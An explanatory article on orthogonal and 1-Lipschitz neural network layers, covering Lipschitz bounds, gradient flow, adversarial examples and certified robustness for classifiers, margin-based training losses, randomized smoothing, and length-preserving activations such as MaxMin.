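# Orthogonal and 1-Lipschitz Layers in Deep Learning: Certified Robustness, Generative Models and Recurrent Networks

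## What a Lipschitz constant measures and what an orthogonal layer preserves

A 1-Lipschitz layer is a neural network layer that never increases the distance between two inputs. An orthogonal layer is a linear layer that keeps that distance exactly the same. Both limit how much a small change in a network's input can change its output. For about a decade, researchers have used such layers to build image classifiers whose predictions provably stay the same under small disturbances, to stabilize the training of generative models, and to help recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, carry information from its beginning to its end. The layers remain rare in mainstream models, mostly because they take extra computing time, reduce accuracy somewhat, and don't combine well with the attention mechanism used in today's language models.

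In a plain feedforward network, a linear layer takes a list of numbers $x$ and returns $Wx + b$, where the matrix $W$ holds the trained weights and $b$ is a fixed shift. An activation function then changes each number separately. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero. The result goes into the next linear layer, and so on to the output. A convolution, which slides a small filter across an image, is also a linear layer, because it is equivalent to multiplying by one very large matrix with a repeating pattern.

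### Measuring stretch

A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space with 784 coordinates. The Euclidean (ℓ2) distance between two such images is the square root of the summed squares of their pixel differences. The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$, named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le L\,\|x - y\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs $x$ and $y$. If $L$ is 3, no change to the input can produce a change in the output more than three times as long. "Every pair" is a demanding phrase: it takes in images that no camera would ever produce, so the constant describes the worst case anywhere in the space and may be far from typical behaviour near real data.

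For a linear layer, the shift $b$ cancels, since $(Wx + b) - (Wy + b) = W(x - y)$, so the Lipschitz constant depends only on how much $W$ can lengthen a vector. The tips of all vectors of length 1 form a sphere, which $W$ maps to an ellipsoid. The half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes are the singular values of $W$. The largest singular value, called the spectral norm and written $\|W\|$, is the layer's Lipschitz constant.

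Two small matrices show what is at stake:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$R$ rotates the plane by about 53 degrees, and both its singular values are 1. $A$ has singular values 2 and 0.1. If the input is nudged horizontally by 0.1, $R$ changes the nudge's direction but not its length, while $A$ doubles its length to 0.2. A vertical nudge of 0.1 also keeps its length under $R$, but $A$ shrinks it to 0.01. One layer of $A$ does little harm, but ten multiply the horizontal nudge by 1,024, to a length of about 102, and shrink the vertical one to $10^{-11}$, which for practical purposes erases it. Ten layers of $R$ leave both nudges at length 0.1.

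$R$ is an orthogonal matrix, meaning that $R^\top R = I$, where $R^\top$ is the transpose (rows and columns swapped) and $I$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Preservation of length follows in one line, for any change $\delta$:

$$\|R\delta\|^2 = \delta^\top R^\top R\,\delta = \delta^\top \delta = \|\delta\|^2.$$

Real layers often have different numbers of inputs and outputs. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that a semi-orthogonal matrix has Lipschitz constant 1 whether it is tall or wide. A tall matrix (at least as many outputs as inputs) with $W^\top W = I$ preserves every distance. A wide matrix with $WW^\top = I$ preserves lengths only in the subspace orthogonal to its kernel, the set of inputs it sends to zero. For example, the single-row matrix $(0.6 \;\; 0.8)$ keeps the full length of a change along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and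 sends any change along $(0.8, -0.6)$ to zero. A network that narrows from thousands of pixels to ten class scores therefore cannot preserve every distance.

As the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains, orthogonal matrices are a special case of 1-Lipschitz matrices. A 1-Lipschitz matrix can be far from orthogonal. Dividing $A$ by its spectral norm gives a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.05. This matrix is 1-Lipschitz because it lengthens no vector, but ten copies of it would destroy vertical information even faster than ten copies of $A$.

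### The product bound and why it is loose

Suppose a layer $f$ with constant $L_f$ feeds a layer $g$ with constant $L_g$. Applying the definition twice gives

$$\|g(f(x)) - g(f(y))\| \le L_g\,\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le L_g L_f\,\|x - y\|.$$

The constant of the chain is at most the product of the two constants, and the same step works for any number of layers. With activations that are themselves 1-Lipschitz, such as ReLU, only the linear layers count, and a network with $K$ of them satisfies

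$$L \le \|W_1\| \cdot \|W_2\| \cdots \|W_K\|.$$

This product bound implies the field's main design rule, that a chain of 1-Lipschitz layers is 1-Lipschitz at any depth. Without such control, a network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with its depth, as *Parseval Networks* (2017) points out. Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, need separate care. Luo and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of a block that computes $x + \phi(x)$ by $1 + L_\phi$. Even if every $\phi$ is 1-Lipschitz, each block contributes a factor of 2, so the bound for twenty blocks is about a million.

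For ordinary networks, the product bound can be far too high. For example, $A$ doubles horizontal changes and shrinks vertical ones to a tenth. If it is followed by a matrix $B$ that shrinks horizontal changes to a tenth and doubles vertical ones, the combined map multiplies every change by 0.2. Each matrix has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4, which is 20 times the true Lipschitz constant.

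Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, work out when the product bound is exact. After the activation, each layer's most stretched output must point in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Activations can do little to align the two directions, since they only scale coordinates one at a time. If the directions are random and the layers are wide, the best possible scaling by factors between 0 and 1 gives an overlap of about $1/\pi$. In an idealised network where each layer has one dominant singular value, every activation would then reduce the true Lipschitz constant by a factor of about $\pi$. With five linear layers and four activations between them, the product bound would be nearly 100 times too high.

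Trained networks have less regular singular values, so Scaman and Virmaux also measured the gap in small ReLU networks with 20 units per layer. They trained these networks on an artificial task with two input coordinates, where a search over a fine grid gives an estimate very close to the true Lipschitz constant. They compared this estimate with the product bound and with SeqLip, their own tighter bound, which accounts for the misalignment between neighbouring layers.

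| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip bound | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product bound is about five times too high at four layers and more than a thousand times too high at ten, because it grows rapidly with depth while the true constant barely changes. For AlexNet, the image classifier that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, the product bound was 36 million and SeqLip gave 5.45 million. Scaman and Virmaux suspected that the product bound is well above the true constant, but a grid search is infeasible in so many dimensions, and they left open how far off either number is.

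Approximating a single layer's spectral norm takes little compute. The power method repeatedly multiplies a vector by $W$ and then $W^\top$ until it settles on the direction of greatest stretch. For a whole network, Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even with only two linear layers and a ReLU layer between them. This means that no known algorithm keeps the running time manageable as the network grows. The difficulty arises because each ReLU unit is either on or off, and each pattern gives a different linear map. With $n$ units there are up to $2^n$ patterns, any of which might have the steepest slope.

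Orthogonal layers avoid this problem. If $P$ and $Q$ are square orthogonal matrices, then $(QP)^\top QP = P^\top Q^\top Q P = I$, so their product is also orthogonal. Orthogonal matrices stretch every direction equally, so there is no most-stretched direction to misalign between layers. For a chain of them, the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant are both 1. Activations and narrowing layers may shrink distances, which can push the true constant below the bound, but the bound starts from a value set by design rather than by training.

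### The same numbers run backwards

Singular values also govern how a network learns. Training adjusts the weights by following the gradient, the list of derivatives that shows how the loss (the training error) responds to each quantity in the network. Backpropagation computes it from the output back to the input. Near any given input, the network acts on small changes like a product of matrices, its Jacobian:

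$$J = W_K D_{K-1} W_{K-1} \cdots D_1 W_1,$$

where each $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix of activation slopes (for ReLU, 1 where a unit is on and 0 where it is off). A small change $\delta$ in the input becomes $J\delta$ at the output. A gradient $g$ at the output becomes $J^\top g$ at the input, so backpropagation multiplies by the transposed layers in reverse order. A matrix and its transpose have the same nonzero singular values. A layer that can double a change on the way forward can therefore double a gradient on the way back, and a direction that the layer crushes carries almost no gradient.

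Over many layers these factors compound. The gradient's length can grow exponentially as it travels back, making the weight updates too large to be useful (the exploding gradient problem), or shrink exponentially, leaving the early layers with almost no training signal (the vanishing gradient problem). *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies* (2017) traces both problems to the largest singular values of the weight matrices and of the activation Jacobians $D_k$.

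The two failures have different conditions. Let $\gamma$ be the steepest slope of the activation. *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) gives the result for a network that reuses one weight matrix at every step: a spectral norm below $1/\gamma$ is enough to make gradients vanish, while a spectral norm above $1/\gamma$ is necessary for them to explode but does not ensure it. The sigmoid activation, an S-shaped curve whose slope never exceeds 1/4, shows how easily the first condition holds. Even with a spectral norm of 2, each step at least halves the gradient, and after ten steps no more than a thousandth remains. Explosion is less certain for the reason that makes the product bound loose, since the gradient may not point in the direction that the next matrix stretches. (The often-cited *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) words these conditions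 with the largest eigenvalue, but the argument multiplies norms, and for that the singular value is the right quantity.)

According to *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (2017), the usual schemes for random starting weights are designed to keep the mean squared singular value of the network's Jacobian near 1. This preserves the size of gradients on average but does not guarantee this in every direction. A Jacobian with singular values 1.4 and 0.2, for example, has a mean squared singular value of exactly 1, yet it shrinks one direction fivefold. Dynamical isometry is the stricter condition that every singular value of the Jacobian lie near 1. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) showed that deep linear networks with random orthogonal weights satisfy it exactly, and that the number of passes over the data they need to learn does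 not grow with depth. That result concerns networks without activations and requires orthogonality only of the starting weights, so training can move them away from it.

### Adversarial examples

Interest in Lipschitz constants for safety dates from 2013. Brau and colleagues credit two groups working independently. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks by slightly altering the input. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the network misclassifies it.

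Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples by choosing a wrong label and using an optimiser to search for the smallest change to an image that would produce it, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. They succeeded for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of pictures, AlexNet labelled every altered image an ostrich, and the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

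In their experiments on handwritten digits, the direction of a change mattered as well as its size. For one small network with two hidden layers, tailored changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 led to a 5% error rate. Singular values explain the difference. Random noise spreads over hundreds of directions, most of which the network hardly amplifies, while an optimiser can find the few that the network amplifies most.

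Szegedy and colleagues offered a similar explanation. They computed an upper bound on the stretch of each of AlexNet's eight weight layers and found values from 2.75 in the first layer to 11 in the fifth. The product of the eight bounds is roughly 790,000, so an invisible change to the input could, as far as the bound shows, produce a very large change in the output. (Scaman and Virmaux, who regard this as the first published bound of its kind, got their larger figure from a different set of trained weights.) Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist. Because the product bound is so loose, 790,000 is weak evidence about AlexNet itself. They suggested penalising large layer norms during training, and much of the later work on 1-Lipschitz networks replaces these penalties with hard constraints.

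The three main applications use the same mathematics for different purposes. A robust classifier needs a proven upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, small enough for the gap between its top two scores to guarantee that small input changes won't alter its prediction. The critic in a Wasserstein GAN scores real and generated samples to estimate the distance between their distributions, and this estimate is only meaningful if the critic's slope is bounded. A recurrent network may apply the same matrix hundreds of times, so it needs a signal that neither vanishes nor explodes.

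## From a Lipschitz bound to a robustness certificate

An image classifier with ten classes computes ten scores and predicts the class with the highest one. To change the prediction, an attacker must alter the image so that another class scores higher. If the network's Lipschitz constant is at most $L$, changing the image by a distance $\varepsilon$ moves the vector of scores by at most $L\varepsilon$. If that movement is too small to close the gap between the two highest scores, called the margin, then no change of size $\varepsilon$ can alter the prediction. The certified radius is the distance up to which this argument holds.

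### The certified radius

Let $F(x)$ be the list of scores for an image $x$, $y$ the class with the highest score, and $j$ any other class. An attacker adds $\delta$ to the image, which changes the scores by $\Delta = F(x+\delta) - F(x)$. The Lipschitz bound gives $\|\Delta\| \le L\|\delta\|$.

What matters for the prediction is the gap between scores $y$ and $j$. For a given length of $\Delta$, the gap shrinks most if the winner falls by some amount $a$, the rival rises by the same amount, and no other score moves. The gap then closes by $2a$, while $\Delta$ has length $\sqrt{a^2 + a^2} = \sqrt{2}\,a$. So the gap can shrink by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of $\Delta$:

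$$F_y(x+\delta) - F_j(x+\delta) \;\ge\; F_y(x) - F_j(x) - \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|.$$

Writing $M$ for the margin, the right-hand side stays positive for every rival as long as

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

Suppose the top two scores are 2.1 and 1.6 and $L = 1$. The margin is 0.5 and the certified radius is $0.5/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.354$. In the worst case, an input change of that length ties the two scores at 1.85.

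Papers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, usually test at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.141. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of this length could shift a single colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values by about two-thirds of a step each. A 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of about 0.2 to certify a prediction at this radius.

Brau and colleagues also state the theorem for other distances. Under the ℓ∞ distance, which measures the largest change to any single coordinate, both scores can move by the full amount at once, so the factor is 2 instead of $\sqrt{2}$. If a two-class model has a single 1-Lipschitz score whose sign decides the class, the certified radius is the absolute value of that score, with no such factor.

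Since $L$ is known before the image is seen, computing the certificate takes one pass through the network. We can infer little about robustness from a large margin unless we know $L$. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but a change of length 0.07 can reduce it to zero. A 1-Lipschitz classifier certifies a radius of 0.24 around the same image.

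The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest image with a different prediction. The two are equal if the gap shrinks at the maximum rate all the way to the decision boundary. Usually it shrinks more slowly, so the network is more robust than its certificate guarantees.

### Certified robust accuracy

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. If a 1-Lipschitz network labels an image of a cat "dog" with a margin of 1, every image within a distance of 0.707 of it also gets the label "dog". Proving correctness would require the true label at prediction time.

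Test images have true labels, so researchers can measure correctness and robustness together. Certified robust accuracy (CRA) at radius $\varepsilon$ is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. At radius zero, CRA is ordinary accuracy. If $M(x,y)$ now denotes the true class's score minus the highest other score, an image counts when $M(x,y) > \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon$. For example, at $\varepsilon = 36/255$ with $L = 1$, a correct prediction with a margin of 0.5 counts, but one with a margin of 0.15 does not, because its certified radius is only 0.106. A wrong prediction never counts, whatever its certified radius.

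CRA can understate robustness on the test set, because some images that miss the threshold may still be safe, but it never overstates it. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that expected accuracy on attacked data can't fall below expected CRA, however an attacker perturbs inputs within $\varepsilon$. The proof assumes that inputs of different classes lie at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, and that a change of up to $\varepsilon$ never alters an input's true class. Estimating expected CRA from a finite test set adds sampling error.

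### Other ways to defend a classifier

Adversarial training searches for a small change to each training image that raises the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. Because the search only approximates the worst case, training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The trained network can be hard to fool, but there is no proof that it is robust. Its accuracy under the best known attack is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower that bound.

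The two kinds of claim are also refuted differently, as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out. A single counterexample inside the certified radius refutes a certificate, but not a statement such as "70% accuracy under attack", which already allows for failures.

Formal verification encodes a trained network and the allowed input changes as a system of constraints, then uses a solver to check whether any allowed change alters the prediction. A complete verifier can always determine the answer given enough time, but the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Mangal and colleagues cite methods that took up to five minutes per image on a small residual network and finished on no more than 80% of cases. Faster verifiers relax the constraints, so they sometimes fail to prove robustness where it exists.

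Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. It works with any base classifier, even one whose weights are secret. Let $\sigma$ be the noise level, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that a noisy copy receives the most common and second most common label. To convert a probability $p$ into a number of standard deviations, find the point $z$ on the standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the area to its left. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ convert to $z_A$ and $z_B$, the certified radius is

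$$\frac{\sigma\,(z_A - z_B)}{2}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the converted values are about 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 0.64.

Brau and colleagues show that the same margin argument applies to randomized smoothing. For any base classifier, adding noise limits the rate at which each converted probability can change to $1/\sigma$, so the gap between two of them closes at a rate of at most $2/\sigma$. Smoothing therefore produces a Lipschitz function by averaging, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network is Lipschitz by construction.

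The averaging takes a lot of computation because the defender has no formula for $p_A$ and $p_B$ and has to estimate them by sampling. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, give about 2,000 passes per input as typical. The timing tests in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) use 100,000 samples per image. Sampling also leaves a chance, usually at most 0.1%, that a certificate is false.

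Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the computationally intensive certificate with a test that takes only one pass. They calibrate the test so that, on average over future inputs, it approves predictions flipped by an attacker at most a chosen fraction of the time (5% in their ImageNet experiment). The test loses the guarantee for each individual input, which a Lipschitz certificate provides, also in one pass.

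### Training for a wide margin

Every feedforward network built from standard layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, so the certificate applies to all of them, but in practice the radii are too small to be useful. With the product bound of 36 million for AlexNet, a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of about 0.0000002.

Dividing the trained network's scores by $L$ doesn't change its certified radii. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2022) notes that the rescaled network is 1-Lipschitz and makes the same predictions. But its margins shrink by the same factor as its Lipschitz constant, which leaves the radii unchanged. The constraint has to be present during training, and the loss has to reward wide margins. Otherwise, a 1-Lipschitz network's certificates may be valid but have radii close to zero.

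The hinge loss does this most directly. For a target radius $\varepsilon$ it equals

$$\max\left(0,\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon - M(x,y)\right).$$

At $\varepsilon = 36/255$ and $L = 1$, an image with a margin of 0.05 contributes a loss of about 0.15, and an image with a margin above 0.2 contributes nothing.

Most classifiers instead use cross-entropy, which converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. An unconstrained network can keep lowering this loss by enlarging all its scores, which increases both the margins and $L$. Béthune and colleagues prove that if training drives the loss to zero, the Lipschitz constant grows without limit. A 1-Lipschitz network can't keep enlarging its scores, so its loss never reaches zero, and the scale of the scores in the loss becomes important.

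Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, set that scale with an offset $u$ and a temperature $t$. They subtract $u$ from the correct class's score, divide all scores by $t$, compute the cross-entropy and multiply the result by $t$. The offset pushes the network to build up a lead for the correct class during training. An offset of $\sqrt{2}$ corresponds to a target radius of 1.

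The temperature $t$ controls how much weight training gives each image. Suppose there are two classes and no offset, and one image has a margin of 0.5 while another is misclassified with a margin of −0.5. At $t = 1$, the misclassified image has a gradient weight of 0.62 and the correct one 0.38. At $t = 1/4$, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on mistakes, which favours accuracy, while a high temperature keeps widening margins that are already positive, which favours large radii.

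Prach and Lampert trained the same small 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10 with five settings, changing $u$ and $t$ in proportion:

| Offset $u$ | Temperature $t$ | Accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 108/255 | CRA at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{2}/16$ | 1/64 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| $\sqrt{2}/4$ | 1/16 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
| $\sqrt{2}$ | 1/4 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 47.9% | 22.2% |
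| $4\sqrt{2}$ | 1 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 46.5% | 30.8% |
| $16\sqrt{2}$ | 4 | 48.2% | 45.2% | 39.4% | 28.6% |

A different setting is best at each radius. The second row's accuracy is 2.4 points lower than the top row's, but its CRA at 36/255 is almost 18 points higher, which is a worthwhile tradeoff. The bottom row is worse than the one above it on every measure.

GloRo, a method from 2021, builds the certificate into the classification task. During training it adds a "not certified" class whose score is the runner-up's score plus $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon$. The top class outscores this extra class exactly when its margin over the runner-up exceeds $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon$, so ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes, including the extra one, trains for certified predictions. With scores of 2.1 and 1.6, $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 36/255$, the extra class scores about 1.8, which is below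 2.1, so the prediction is certified. If $\varepsilon$ rises to 0.5, the extra class scores about 2.31 and the prediction is not certified.

EMMA (2023) adjusts the offset to each image. According to Brau and colleagues, it requires a large radius against the class that is close to winning, whereas a fixed offset requires the same radius against all classes. For a photograph of a cat, training focuses on the gap between "cat" and "dog" rather than the gap between "cat" and "lorry".

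A 1-Lipschitz function can only change so fast between two images of different classes, which limits the margins it can achieve. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) designed the loss in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* around this limit. It puts less weight on increasing margins that already comfortably exceed the target, which leaves more of the network's capacity for widening the margins of most images.

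### Is the constraint to blame for lost accuracy?

Béthune and colleagues argue that 1-Lipschitz classifiers can represent boundaries of any shape between classes, so limited expressive power does not explain their reputation for low accuracy. The constraint limits how steeply the scores change, but the predicted class depends only on the sign of the gap between scores. They trained one 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce a nearly fractal boundary, a Koch snowflake. Another reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which requires memorising the labels.

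They put much of the blame on the default temperature of 1, which suits the large scores of unconstrained networks. After tuning the loss, they reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network.

They also identified the function at each end of the trade-off. The first is the signed distance function, which gives each point's distance to the boundary of the most accurate possible classifier, with a sign for the class. No classifier of equal accuracy has larger certificates. The second function maximises the average certified radius, counting the radii of wrong predictions as negative. It is the ideal critic of a Wasserstein GAN, but it can be a very poor classifier. Béthune and colleagues construct pairs of non-overlapping classes on which its error rate is arbitrarily close to 50%. Raising the temperature moves cross-entropy training towards this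 second function.

The argument is convincing about what 1-Lipschitz networks can represent. It is weaker as a defence of their results, because memorising random labels is no evidence of accuracy on new images, and a network tuned for accuracy has a smaller certified radius. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Béthune and colleagues, tuning the loss makes a given architecture either more robust and less accurate, or the reverse. Improving both requires a better architecture, more capacity or more data.

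Such a curve may exist. Mangal and colleagues point out that accuracy and robustness don't conflict in principle if the classes are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, which seems to hold for standard image datasets. They also cite a theorem by Leino (2023) that, under this condition, some function classifies every input correctly and has certificates equal to the true distance to the boundary. But approximating that function with an ordinary piecewise-linear network takes more capacity than robustness alone would, and training isn't guaranteed to find it.

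### Do small ℓ2 balls match real attacks?

All these certificates assume an attacker who can alter any pixel but must keep the total change within a small Euclidean distance. Real attackers have used special eyeglasses to fool face recognition and stuck patches on stop signs to make a vehicle's classifier read them as speed limit signs. Critics say the assumed attacker is too weak, because nothing forces a real one to keep changes small, and too strong, because few attackers control every pixel.

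Even an attacker who makes small changes may not measure them in ℓ2 distance. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 2 of 255 steps is tiny in ℓ∞ distance, but has an ℓ2 length of 0.43, three times the usual test radius. The problem is milder for data with fewer coordinates. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) converts a small ℓ∞ budget into an ℓ2 radius. On one dataset of network traffic, 69% of samples were classified correctly and certified at that radius with one language model, and 55% with another.

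Mangal and colleagues defend small balls as a minimum requirement, because a model that fails under invisible changes is not safe under visible ones. They also argue that no one can write down a general definition of "looks the same to a person". A second neural network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make the proof worthless. The same mathematics also covers some larger changes to an image after a change of variables. For example, a rotation may move thousands of pixels, but a single angle describes it, and a defender can bound that angle. These are good reasons to study small balls, but they don't show that a certificate for one protects a deployed system.

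Cullen and colleagues make that last point in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025). They warn that users may read more into the word "guaranteed" than the mathematics supports, and that practitioners lack clear criteria for choosing between certification schemes. They also note that attacked inputs can receive certificates too, a paradox they call "detection without distinction". *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) had already shown an example in which a smoothed classifier mislabelled an altered image with a certified radius of 0.24, compared with only 0.13 for the original.

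Mangal and colleagues had answered part of this objection two years earlier. Distance is symmetric, so if an attacker moved an image by at most $\varepsilon$, the original lies within $\varepsilon$ of the image the system receives. If the received image has a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$, the original must have the same predicted class. A system can therefore refuse every input that it can't certify, and no attack within $\varepsilon$ will have changed the answers it does give. This argument doesn't cover the 2020 attack, which makes changes larger than $\varepsilon$, and a defender who never sees the original can't check whether that has happened. Attackers can also harm users by making the system refuse legitimate inputs.

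*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same inequality to build a detector. An attack within the budget can only just cross the decision boundary, so its margin is small, and the detector rejects inputs with small margins. With a 1-Lipschitz network, the detector provably catches every successful attack within the budget. For ordinary networks, the paper replaces the unknown Lipschitz constant with a local estimate. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, its detectors rejected every attack tested within the budget, with a formal proof for 62% to 82% of the attacks. The main drawback is false alarms. At a radius of 0.5, one detector rejected 93.6% of clean images, though adversarial training of the classifier cut this to 32.2%.

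Another response to the mismatch is to choose a distance that suits the data. The margin argument doesn't require images or Euclidean distance. Brau and colleagues describe work by Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025) that certifies text classifiers under an extension of the Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. One pass through the network then gives a radius in whole edits. A radius of 2 means that two or fewer edits cannot change the predicted class. Massena and colleagues (2026) apply Lipschitz certificates to segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel, for example to outline an organ in a medical scan.

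## Why layers should preserve gradient length, not only bound it

A 1-Lipschitz network produces large certified radii only if its scores change at close to the maximum rate the bound allows. Bounding each layer doesn't ensure this. If $J$ is the Jacobian of a 1-Lipschitz layer and a gradient $g$ arrives at its output, backpropagation passes $J^\top g$ on to the layer before it, and

$$\|J^\top g\| \le \|J\|\,\|g\| \le \|g\|.$$

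A 1-Lipschitz layer can preserve the gradient's length or reduce it but cannot increase it, so no layer can restore length lost in another. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) call this problem gradient norm attenuation in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*.

Suppose every layer passes on 0.9 of the gradient's length. After 10 layers 35% remains, after 20 layers 12%, and after 50 layers 0.5%, so the first layers of a deep network receive a very weak training signal. The shrinkage also reduces the trained network's certified radius. If the network outputs a single score, the slope of that score is the length of its gradient at the input. The Lipschitz bound allows a slope of 1, but the 20-layer network's slope is only 0.12. If the sign of the score decides between two classes, an image at distance 1 from the decision boundary has a score, and therefore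 a certified radius, of about 0.12. Rescaling the score wouldn't enlarge that radius.

A layer with Jacobian $J$ preserves gradient norm if $\|J^\top g\| = \|g\|$ for every $g$, and a chain of such layers does too. For a linear layer this means $WW^\top = I$, which requires at least as many inputs as outputs. For example, the single-row matrix $(0.6 \;\; 0.8)$ turns a gradient of 2 into $(1.2, 1.6)$, which also has length 2. A network that narrows towards its output can therefore preserve the length of every gradient, though not every distance. A widening layer with $W^\top W = I$ preserves every distance but can shorten gradients.

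A slope of 1 matters most for two functions from the theory of robust classification, the signed distance function and the ideal Wasserstein critic, which both have it almost everywhere. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) consider networks that have this slope almost everywhere and whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1. They prove that replacing each matrix with a suitable one whose singular values all equal 1 leaves the function unchanged, so restricting the search to orthogonal layers excludes none of these functions. Many practical tasks don't need slope 1 everywhere, so the theorem is only a guide for them.

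### How ReLU wastes slope

Orthogonal weights stop the linear layers from shrinking the gradient, but the activations between them can still shrink it. ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs, so it zeroes the gradient through any unit whose input is negative.

Limiting each weight matrix to a spectral norm of at most 1 can reduce the slope of the function a ReLU network computes. For example, without this limit, two ReLU units compute the absolute value exactly, since $|x| = \mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x)$. The first layer produces $x$ and $-x$, and the second adds their ReLU outputs. Both weight matrices have spectral norm $\sqrt{2}$. Dividing each by $\sqrt{2}$ satisfies the limit, but the network then computes $|x|/2$, which has half the slope.

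Anil and colleagues study networks with one output, weights of spectral norm at most 1, and 1-Lipschitz activations that act on each coordinate separately and are monotonic (never switching between rising and falling). They prove that if the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear, so any nonlinear network of this kind loses gradient length on some inputs. For ReLU, this is because the gradient keeps its full length only where every unit that affects the output is on, and a ReLU network whose units are always on is a chain of linear layers. The absolute value function has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere but isn't linear, so these networks cannot represent it exactly. The theorem also covers sigmoid and tanh.

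The conflict also appears on real data. Anil and colleagues trained a ReLU network on the MNIST handwritten digits with orthogonal weights and a total Lipschitz bound of 10, but the steepest slopes they measured on the training images were closer to 8. Tightening the bound also kept more units on. Without a constraint, almost no unit was on for more than 40% of the images. In the worst constrained case, about 10% of the units were on for all the images and so acted as linear functions.

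### Activations that preserve length

MaxMin takes units in pairs and returns the larger value first and the smaller second, so it turns $(-1, 3)$ into $(3, -1)$. If the gradient $(0.6, 0.8)$ arrives at the output, backpropagation undoes the swap and passes on $(0.8, 0.6)$. Both gradients have length 1. ReLU would turn the same pair into $(0, 3)$ and pass on $(0, 0.8)$, losing a fifth of the gradient's length. MaxMin is still nonlinear, because whether it swaps the two numbers depends on their values.

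A network with MaxMin can represent the absolute value without halving its slope. The first layer produces $(x/\sqrt{2},\, -x/\sqrt{2})$, and MaxMin sorts this into $(|x|/\sqrt{2},\, -|x|/\sqrt{2})$. The output layer takes the difference and divides it by $\sqrt{2}$, which gives exactly $|x|$. Both matrices have spectral norm 1. The theorem about linear networks doesn't apply because MaxMin acts on two coordinates together.

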